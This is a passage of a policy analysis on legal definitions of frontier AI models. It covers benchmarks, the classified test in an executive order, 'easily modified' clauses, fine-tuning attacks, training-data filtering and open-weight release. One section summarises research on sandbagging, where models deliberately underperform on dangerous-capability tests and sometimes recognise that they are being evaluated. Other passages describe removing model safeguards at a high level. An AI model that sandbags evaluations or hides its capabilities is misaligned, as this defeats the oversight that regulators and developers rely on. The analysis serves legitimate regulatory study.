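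The clause's reference point was fixed in time, so the law would automatically cover smaller training runs as algorithms improved. A developer could also apply the clause before training, because it depended on the performance reasonably expected from the planned compute.

The reference model was hypothetical, because no known model had passed 10²⁶ operations in 2024. A developer would have had to estimate how such a model would have performed, then predict whether its own model would do as well. The bill named no benchmarks and did not say how to combine conflicting results. If a model was expected to match the reference at mathematics but fall short at programming, it would be unclear whether its performance counted as "similar or greater".

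The benchmarks also measured general ability, so the clause would have treated two equally capable models alike even if only one had learned much about dangerous subjects. It would have updated the compute threshold while keeping the assumption that risk rises with general ability. An agency could have made compliance easier by publishing an equivalent compute figure each year, but *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that, under a federal statute with this wording, companies could challenge such figures in court unless the statute expressly authorised them.

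### Benchmarks as evidence in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses benchmark results but sets no threshold score. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

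The Commission considers seven criteria in Annex XIII when deciding whether to designate a model. Some concern inputs, such as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the training compute. Others concern the model's performance on benchmarks and other evaluations, its reach among businesses and its number of registered users. The Annex does not assign weights to the criteria, and a model need not satisfy all of them.

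This lets the Commission designate a model whose training compute understates its capabilities, such as a distilled one. It can weigh a high benchmark score together with evidence about the model's use, and it can disregard a test that has become too easy. The Act also authorises it to supplement the benchmarks and indicators as technology changes. However, designation is less predictable, because a developer below the compute threshold can't look up a score that would keep its model out of the category. The Annex also lets widespread use count in favour of designation, so a designated model may not be capable of helping with an attack.

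### The classified test in Executive Order 14409

In the United States, *Executive Order 14409* (2026) goes furthest in basing a legal category on a test of dangerous ability. Section 3(a) directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The process is also to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Under the order, the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser.

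The wording leaves some doubt about what the director determines. The phrase most naturally refers to the threshold. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien instead take it to mean the decision about which models qualify. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the director determines both.

Participation is voluntary. Developers may ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. They may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The designation also has a defensive purpose, since another section of the order directs CISA to help bodies such as rural hospitals and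 local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate.

A developer that never asks for an assessment may not know whether its model is covered. Rosen and O'Brien's commentary identifies a related gap: companies often use their most capable models internally long before release, and may never release some of them. The order's access period runs up to a planned release to partners, so a model kept inside the company could fall outside it. The commentary also recommends extending the test beyond cyber to CBRN weapons and automated AI research.

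#### What the government has disclosed

The White House said on August 3, 2026 that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

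People briefed on White House meetings the next day described some of the framework's contents to Axios. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of the last two terms. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) also reports that the framework excludes open models. If the account is right, the working definition differs from the one the order suggests. "State of the art" depends on what rivals have built, and whether a model is closed-source does not depend on its score on a cyber test. Two models with identical scores could be classified differently because one developer planned to publish its model's weights.

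The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on September 10. Five days later, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described 132 pages of records that the government had released after the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Redactions covered almost everything of substance. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration reached an agreement with the group in September but later declined to produce key documents.

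In October, two Democratic senators asked officials about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The names of the participating companies have also been hard to establish. In August, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

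Outsiders also have fewer government test results to compare with the classified ones. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) concerns reports that the administration told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In November, an Associated Press story carried by PBS, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

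#### Whether developers can really decline

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a broad launch in July.

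These events show that the government could pressure developers, although the export controls rested on a separate power and did not depend on the order's designation. A developer may legally refuse to take part, but it has reason to fear the government's response. The category's vagueness is therefore a more serious problem than it would be in a purely optional programme. The Congressional Research Service points to the opposite danger, that major developers might decline to take part and leave gaps in coverage. Companies with less to lose from a dispute with the government are probably more likely to decline.

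#### How much needs to be secret

Governments have good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Attackers could learn from a published set of cyber tasks which methods the government considers most dangerous, or what its own specialists can do. Developers could train a model on the published tasks, or train it to fail just enough of them to stay below the cut-off. A classified test can also include tasks based on unpatched vulnerabilities.

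De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should be classified, but wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger designation and the standard of evidence. She cites export controls as a precedent. For decades, the government published thresholds such as encryption key lengths, so companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, she proposes a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by secret tests.

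That division would preserve most of the benefits of secrecy. A developer that knew the government tests for automated attacks on well-defended networks would not have the answers to the test, though it might learn something about the government's priorities. An exact public cut-off on a secret test would be of little use to a company that could not run the test. A developer would get more from a public list of capabilities, a few sample tasks and a prompt private answer about its own model.

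*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outside body with the relevant expertise can catch mistakes. If the test has a faulty task or the testers use poor supporting software, the same agency that made the error would have to notice it.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. This answers the objection without publishing the test, although centres that rely on Defense Department contracts would be more independent of developers than of the government.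 The proposal also would not help a company predict its status. The written reasons and appeal to another authority that De Mooy calls for would do more to help a developer that believed the NSA had made a mistake.

The three designs assign the main choices as follows.

| Choice | SB 1047, May 2024 version | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Common benchmarks of general performance, which the bill does not name | The Commission, which can supplement the benchmarks | Federal security agencies, in secret |
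| Elicitation | Left to the developer's reasonable judgement | Not specified in Article 51 or Annex XIII | Not public |
| Reference | A 10²⁶ model of 2024 | The most advanced models | Not public, but reportedly the state of the art |
| Cut-off | "Similar or greater" performance | No fixed score | A classified threshold set by the NSA director |

### Saturation and leaked questions

A benchmark saturates when leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Scores on CyberGym rose from about 12 to 83 percent in less than a year. Near the maximum, some of the remaining failures may come from faulty tasks, and further improvement in the models barely raises their scores.

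The effect of saturation on a law depends on what the law's cut-off means. If the cut-off marks a dangerous level of ability, every new model may in fact belong above it, and the regulator then needs a harder test to decide which models require the strongest precautions. Saturation is more damaging if the law uses relative performance, as SB 1047's clause did, because a model that barely matches the 2024 reference and one that far exceeds it could both score 98 percent.

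Scores can also rise when a benchmark's questions leak into training data. Developers train models on huge collections of internet text, which may include the questions and their answers. A model can then recall an answer without being able to solve a similar problem. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by writing new problems to match an established public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models showed little sign of having memorised the old ones.

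An error of 8 points matters only if a model scores near the cut-off. Keeping the questions private reduces the problem, but each test run on a developer's own servers reveals them to that developer. Test builders therefore need a supply of new questions, and they must show that each new set is as hard as the last, because a change in difficulty could alter a model's legal status even if the model stayed the same.

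### Weak elicitation

A low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. For example, allowing more attempts can greatly increase a model's measured success rate. If a model has a chance *p* of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At *p* = 0.1, that chance is 10 percent for one attempt, 65 percent for ten and 96 percent for thirty.

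The number of attempts a benchmark score should allow depends on the danger. A model that is right once in thirty attempts is much less useful in a laboratory than in a cyberattack. An attacker can often try repeatedly and see at once what worked, while someone following bad advice in a laboratory may lose weeks and have no easy way of finding the mistake. A legal definition that uses a model's score is therefore incomplete unless it states how many attempts count.

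A model's benchmark score also depends on the software used with it. InterCode-CTF is a set of hacking exercises at roughly high-school level. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 95 percent using straightforward prompting, ordinary tools and multiple attempts. Earlier teams had reported 29 and 72 percent. The teams used different models, so these methods do not explain the whole difference, but a regulator relying on the 29 percent result would have badly underestimated what language models could do by the end of the same year.

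Safeguards can also lower a score, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may decline a virology question it could answer correctly. If the refusal counts as a wrong answer, the score reflects both the model's safeguards and its ability. Executive Order 14110's definition covered models regardless of their safeguards, so testers would have needed a version without the refusal training. The published text of Executive Order 14409 does not specify which version's score counts.

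### Models that recognise tests or underperform

Most benchmarks rest on the assumption that a model does its best, so a model told to do badly can appear less capable than it is. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects. The models' scores on those questions fell, while their general performance held up. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could do something similar, and a regulator that saw only the scores might not notice.

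Models have also underperformed without being told to. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test and a document saying that a high score would lead to the removal of their arithmetic abilities. Some models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave more wrong answers than they otherwise did. The setting was artificial, but a legal cut-off creates a similar consequence for high scores, and models may learn about the cut-off from their training data.

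A model that underperforms only in tests must be able to recognise them. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real-world ones in a set of 1,000. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human reference. This ability does not prove that a model will behave differently in tests. Testers can look for signs of deliberate failure, such as errors on easy questions from a model that answers harder ones, or fine-tune the model on the task to see whether its score jumps.

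### Cut-offs without a known link to harm

Lawmakers need a reason for the cut-off they choose, even if the score is measured perfectly. The experts' average of 22.1 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test is a natural reference point, but nobody has shown that harm becomes likely at that level. The experts got most of the questions wrong and can still do virology, because in a laboratory they can repeat an experiment, ask a colleague or look at the result. A model that outscores them has more of one kind of knowledge, but whether that helps a novice do the work has to be tested separately.

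A cut-off based on human scores also depends on who took the test and under what conditions. Less experienced virologists would probably have produced a lower cut-off, and experts given more time or better incentives would probably have produced a higher one. Using a human cut-off may be reasonable, but a regulator who writes "expert level" into a rule has to decide whose performance that means.

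### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

These weaknesses affect high and low scores differently. A good dangerous-capability benchmark tests something that an attacker would need from the model. If the model can't do it even under strong elicitation, it probably can't provide that help. If the model can, the attacker may still lack materials, skill or some other ability that the benchmark does not test.

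Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test with strong elicitation gives high scores to 95 percent of the dangerous models and 50 percent of the harmless ones. The table shows the expected numbers for this test and for a weaker one that gives high scores to 60 percent of the dangerous models and 30 percent of the harmless ones.

| Test | Low scorers | Share of low scorers that are dangerous | High scorers | Share of high scorers that are dangerous |
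|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation | 45.5 | 1 percent | 54.5 | 17 percent |
| Weak elicitation | 67 | 6 percent | 33 | 18 percent |

Under strong elicitation, a low score reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 1 percent. A high score raises it only to 17 percent, so most high-scoring models are harmless. Under weak elicitation, a high score means almost the same, but a low-scoring model is more than five times as likely to be dangerous as it would be under strong elicitation. A regulator that wants to exempt models for low scores should therefore focus on improving elicitation and detecting models that fail deliberately.

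A low benchmark score should exempt a model only for the abilities that the benchmark tests. A virology benchmark does not measure whether a model can help with cyberattacks, and a model that fails at one method of attack might succeed at another that the benchmark leaves out. New supporting software can also raise the score of an unchanged model, which makes old results less useful. A regulator can use a high score as grounds for a more expensive investigation. As more models reach the top of existing benchmarks, fewer will qualify for the exemption, unless test builders find harder tasks that an attacker would still need the model to do.

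## Definitions that ask how easily a model can be modified

Executive Order 14110 covered any model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at dangerous tasks. Benchmarks test a model as it stands, but a regulator applying this definition also has to judge what the model could do if someone easily modified it.

A model can perform very differently before and after modification. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how the larger one performed on long written questions about biological threats. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained it further, it beat the human experts, who scored about 20 percent. The zero would be the relevant result if the order said only "exhibits",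 but the modification clause makes the later score relevant too, provided the change was easy.

### Safeguards, knowledge and tools

People can modify a model in several ways. Removing its safeguards gives users access to abilities the model already has. Fine-tuning it on specialist material can add knowledge it lacked. Adding tools, such as a web browser or software for running programs, increases what the system can do without changing the model's parameters.

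The order covered models regardless of their safeguards, so a model with a dangerous ability already counted even if it refused requests to use that ability. The words "easily modified" therefore mattered most for models that lacked the ability at release but could gain it through added knowledge or tools.

It can be hard to tell whether a model lacks knowledge or is only suppressing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. A little more training on a related task can restore the hidden abilities. A model that fails a biology test may therefore need only a few hours of training to pass it, or it may need to learn the subject from the beginning.

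The order left open whether connecting a model to a tool, such as a browser, counts as modifying it. It defined an AI model as "a component of an information system", according to the glossary in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). On a strict reading, a browser is a separate component, so connecting one does not modify the model. A regulator could argue that "performance" means performance in use, with whatever software people normally add.

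The answer matters because tools can greatly change what a model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told NTIA that new prompting techniques, supporting software and fine-tuning have all extended models' abilities in ways that are hard to predict.

### What "easily" could mean

The order did not specify how to measure ease of modification or who had to find the modification easy. A regulator could measure ease in money, compute, data, skill or time, and the same modification may be easy by one measure and hard by another.

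Modifying a model looks most alarmingly easy when measured by the time it takes. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, people can remove the safety controls from some open models in minutes, but that figure applies to someone who already has the software and knows how to use it.

The data for a fine-tuning attack can cost far more than the compute. *Deep Ignorance* describes attacks that tried to teach small models about hazardous biology. They took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. The researchers who had built the training documents and accompanying tests put the cost of their whole collection at more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble, because it takes more expertise. Once someone publishes such a collection,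 however, others can use it for free.

Skill raises the same problem. NTIA notes that people who strip the safeguards from an open model can freely distribute the result, and Wallace and colleagues mention that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. Once one skilled person has made and shared such a version, others can simply download it. A definition that asked whether a novice could modify the model would therefore exclude some models that novices could easily obtain in modified form. It would be better to assume that someone competent modifies the model and shares the result, at least for changes that people are likely to publish.

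A more precise clause might cover a model if three machine-learning engineers could bring it above a stated capability threshold within a month, for less than $100,000 in compute and data. These figures are arbitrary, but a developer could test its model against them, which it can't do with the word "easily".

The clause would also need to specify the date on which a model is assessed. Customising a model already takes far less skill and computing power than training one, and NTIA expected the gap to keep widening. MIRI adds that wide experimentation with a published model may uncover abilities that nobody expected. A model could therefore fall outside the definition on the day of its release and inside it a year later, even if its developer had done nothing. The developer of a closed model could then add safeguards or withdraw it, but the developer of an open-weight model would have new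 legal duties for something it no longer controlled.

### How laws treat modified models

Later rules mostly avoid the word "easily", and two of them measure a modification by the compute it uses. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reproduces a separate clause on fine-tuning from the final version of California's vetoed SB 1047. Under that clause, a model made by fine-tuning a covered model would itself have been covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

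Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original is a model with systemic risk and the company cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

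Suppose that somebody fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this takes:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, the compute costs $420. The table compares this with the two rules. Its first row assumes the developer trained the original on 15 trillion tokens. The parameter count is the same in both runs, so the modifier reaches a third of the original compute with a third as many tokens, or 5 trillion.

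| Rule | Compute needed to pass the line | Multiple of the example | Tokens needed for a 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, original compute known | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5,000 | 5 trillion |
| European Commission, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 8,000 | About 8 trillion |
| SB 1047, fine-tuning clause | 3 × 10²⁵ | About 71,000 | About 71 trillion |

A billion tokens is roughly ten thousand books' worth of text, more than three times as much as the attackers used in *Deep Ignorance*. Yet training on that much text takes far less compute than any of these thresholds. Both rules would miss the cheap changes that the executive order's clause was meant to cover. SB 1047's cost condition hardly mattered, because at 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost $30 million, three times the minimum.

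The compute rules make more sense as a way to decide who is responsible for a modified model. A company that adapts a model to answer questions about its products should not have to take on all the original developer's duties, and under the Commission's guideline it does not. The rule does little to prevent deliberate misuse, but a lower threshold would hardly help, since a terrorist group that fine-tuned a model would not register as its provider. Only the original developer can be expected to comply, and it has to act before the release. SB 1047 partly reflected this by treating versions fine-tuned with compute below its threshold as derivatives of the original model and extending the original developer's safety duties to them.

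#### The FRONTIER Act's "substantial modification"

Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a significant change in how a developer deploys a model would count as a "substantial modification" if it calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples include releasing weights, "enabling a new fine-tuning capability" and adding a new feature. Large developers would have to explain in their published safety frameworks how they identify such changes, because the changes would trigger a duty to disclose.

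This wording fits the bill's compute count poorly, but it suits the problem of modification much better than a compute threshold does. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone modify it, and the bill places a duty on the original developer when it publishes them. The reference to new features also covers tools, though the bill elsewhere excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute".

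The definition is partly circular, since a change is substantial only if it makes an assessment necessary, and the bill does not say when an assessment is necessary. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to issue the criteria.

The bill is also unclear about outsiders who modify a published model. If a student downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it for an afternoon, the bill's counting rule, read literally, includes the original run in the total for the student's version, so the student has trained a frontier model. The heaviest duties would not apply, because the student would not have the revenue or spending of a large developer. California, New York and Illinois use a similar counting rule and could face the same question. A court would probably avoid treating the student's version this way, but legislators could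 settle the question by stating whose compute counts.

### Testing the worst case

A developer can find out what others might do with its model by trying it first. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a compute budget of at least a million dollars, but who cannot train a comparable model from scratch.

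The researchers first made a version that almost never refused, with little loss of general ability. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using a browser and a command-line terminal. They compared these versions with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats.

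In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and below it on the rest. On four external tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though some of the training targeted that skill.

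The cybersecurity training achieved less. Scores on professional-level hacking exercises rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless the testers gave it hints. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Many of its failures had little to do with security knowledge, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches too early.

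As with benchmarks, a low score is more informative than a high one. If a skilled team with a million-dollar budget can't bring the model up to the threshold, people with less money and skill probably can't either. A high score doesn't show that the modification is easy, because the team might have needed its whole budget. Developers could find out how much was needed by repeating the test at several budgets, such as $1,000, $100,000 and $1 million, and reporting the score at each. The gpt-oss results suggest this would be worth doing. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from the browser, so a much cheaper effort might have achieved much of it.

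The study is limited as evidence of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was fairly small, that the supporting software was simple and that they did not try to restore knowledge by repeating part of the original training. They also could not fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated those models' full abilities, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over them than it was. OpenAI was also testing a product it wanted to release, so an outside team repeating the work would add some confidence.

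### Making a model harder to modify

A developer could also avoid the modification clause by making dangerous abilities hard to reach, but safeguards added after the main training run have not achieved this. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one round of adjustments to the model's parameters.

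In their study, the researchers tried to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, first removing documents about dual-use biology from the data for some of them. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a small language model then checked some of the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay in. The strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training run and 9 percent in a shorter final stage. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much compute as training.

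The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They withstood attacks of up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the earlier safeguards could resist. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly weakened the comparison safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This matters for legal responsibility because a company that adapts a model for innocent purposes could otherwise disable its protections by accident.

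Ten thousand training steps is still a small obstacle, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more. The largest attack used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. It would have had to be 600 times larger for the attacker to count as a provider under the Commission's guideline. Filtering hinders attackers more by making them find the material that the developer removed.

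Filtering also offered little protection when testers gave the model a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Adding a technique that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material stopped the model from using the abstract, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents. Search tools may therefore undo much of filtering's benefit where dangerous information is easy to find, though a person could also find that information without the model.

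Filtering works only if the developer removes enough material. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets used for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that reduction. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Hacking ability draws heavily on ordinary programming, so a developer would probably struggle to filter it out without making the model worse at legitimate work.

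It is uncertain how well these results carry over to larger models, since the models in the study were small. The tests also used multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), by a larger group that includes several of the same researchers, treats the field's main technical questions as unsolved. Companies are working on them too. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, which develops the open-weight Inkling models, describes research into whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. If they can't, every improvement in open models will also make dangerous capabilities easier to reach.

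### The dispute over open-weight models

A company that keeps its model's weights private can filter the model's inputs and outputs and enforce rules on its use, as the UK AI Security Institute points out. It permanently loses these controls if it publishes the weights. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) say that existing governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can withdraw, and they reject a simple choice between open and closed.

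NTIA accepted the facts about irreversibility in its July 2024 report but did not recommend restrictions. After reviewing 332 public comments, it concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open models or to rule out doing so later. It assessed marginal risk by comparing open models with closed ones and other existing technology. Users can sometimes get around the safeguards of closed models too, so some misuse would happen anyway. NTIA listed the drawbacks of restrictions as less transparency, slower research on safety and security, and the possible loss of investment and talent to more permissive countries. It advised the government to collect evidence, set thresholds and keep the power to act, including by restricting access.

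This advice depends on finding evidence of a serious risk in time, but NTIA conceded that proof might appear only after developers had built or released models with the relevant capability. A regulator that waits too long can still order a recall of most products, but it can't recall open weights, so it can at best prevent the next release.

NTIA's proposal to track how far open models lag behind closed ones is a partial answer because a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model gives the government some warning, though the warning may be short. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. The FRONTIER Act would allow about six months just to write the criteria for a substantial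 modification.

Another weakness of marginal-risk tests is that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. Suppose a regulator permits any open model that scores no more than 3 points above the best existing one on a test of dangerous ability. Ten releases could each pass and together raise the best score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues make the same point about their own comparison with rival models and advise developers to consider absolute risk too. A regulator could do so by combining the marginal test with a fixed ceiling.

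The ease of removing an open model's safeguards is a good reason not to rely on tests of those safeguards, but it is no reason to skip tests of the model's abilities. Some people argue that testing open models is pointless because users will remove the safeguards anyway. The Tech Policy Press article disagrees and argues that the US government's review of AI risks should include open models, which the federal testing framework reportedly leaves out. It describes how a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a modified open model for help with making a dangerous virus and received an answer. The example shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but not that the answer would have been useful. Testers could examine both the refusals and the usefulness of the answers by working with a modified version, as OpenAI did.

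Staged release is a compromise between publishing a model's weights immediately and never publishing them. Thinking Machines Lab says developers should ask whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, for instance whether defenders have had time to prepare. It proposes the most open form of release that the evidence supports. This approach leaves publishing the weights, which is irreversible, until last, but it relies on the developer to delay a release that may be commercially valuable.

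*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten critical gaps in the country's approach to AI safety. One is insufficient safeguards for irreversible release, which the committee wants strengthened. The UK has no legislation on frontier AI safety, and its AI Security Institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to new models.

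The committee also recognises that most of the leading models, open and closed, come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction. Hedlin names Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash among the most capable open ones and wants the United States to develop safer alternatives. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish the weights. A national rule can require a domestic developer to test modified versions before release, but it can't stop people from downloading a model published abroad. The committee has asked for evidence on how the UK could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

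## Definitions that ask how much a model helps non-experts

The first example of danger in Executive Order 14110, "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons, depends on people as well as the model, unlike a benchmark score or the result of a fine-tuning test. To apply this wording, a regulator has to decide who counts as a non-expert, which task they attempt, what resources they would have without the model, and how much improvement is substantial. The order leaves these choices open, and different choices can give different answers for the same model.

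### Who the non-experts are and what they attempt

A non-expert could be someone with no scientific education or a chemist who has never studied biology. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has a similar purpose, refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree. Both policies therefore describe people who know more science than most of the public.

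The measured uplift depends on who counts as a non-expert. Science graduates are more likely to succeed unaided, which leaves less room for improvement. But they are also better able to follow a model's advice and notice when it is wrong, so a model that helps them a great deal might do nothing for someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

Formal qualifications are an unreliable guide to expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) discusses Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology, but one proposed reason for the failure is that he misunderstood an elementary point about a bacterial toxin. A definition should therefore judge expertise in relation to the task, because someone with advanced training may still be close to a novice at it.

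The order joins designing, synthesising, acquiring and using a weapon with "or", so on a literal reading it covers a model that helps substantially with any one of them. But an attacker who has to make a weapon must get through every stage. If a project has four independent stages and a novice has a 50 percent chance of completing each, the chance of completing all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. A model that raises the chance at one stage by 40 percentage points, to 90 percent, raises the overall chance by only 5 points, to about 11 percent. If another stage is impossible for the novice, the overall gain is zero.

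A definition also needs a time limit. If a model cuts the time novices need for a project from 18 months to 12, a test with a 12-month deadline will show a large effect, but one with a two-year deadline may show none.

### Measuring uplift as a difference or a ratio

Let p₀ be the share of people who complete a task with the baseline resources, and p₁ the share who complete it when they also have the model. Testers can express uplift in two ways:

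- **Difference:** p₁ − p₀
- **Risk ratio:** p₁ / p₀

These can rank the same two cases in opposite orders.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 3 percent | 2 percentage points | 20 | 3 |
| 30 percent | 45 percent | 15 percentage points | 150 | 1.5 |

A rule covering any model that at least doubles the success rate would include the first case and exempt the second, even though the second adds more than seven times as many successes. A rule that required a rise of at least 10 percentage points would do the opposite. A regulator could cover models that pass either cut-off, but would then need to set a minimum success rate, because otherwise a rise from one in a million to two in a million would count.

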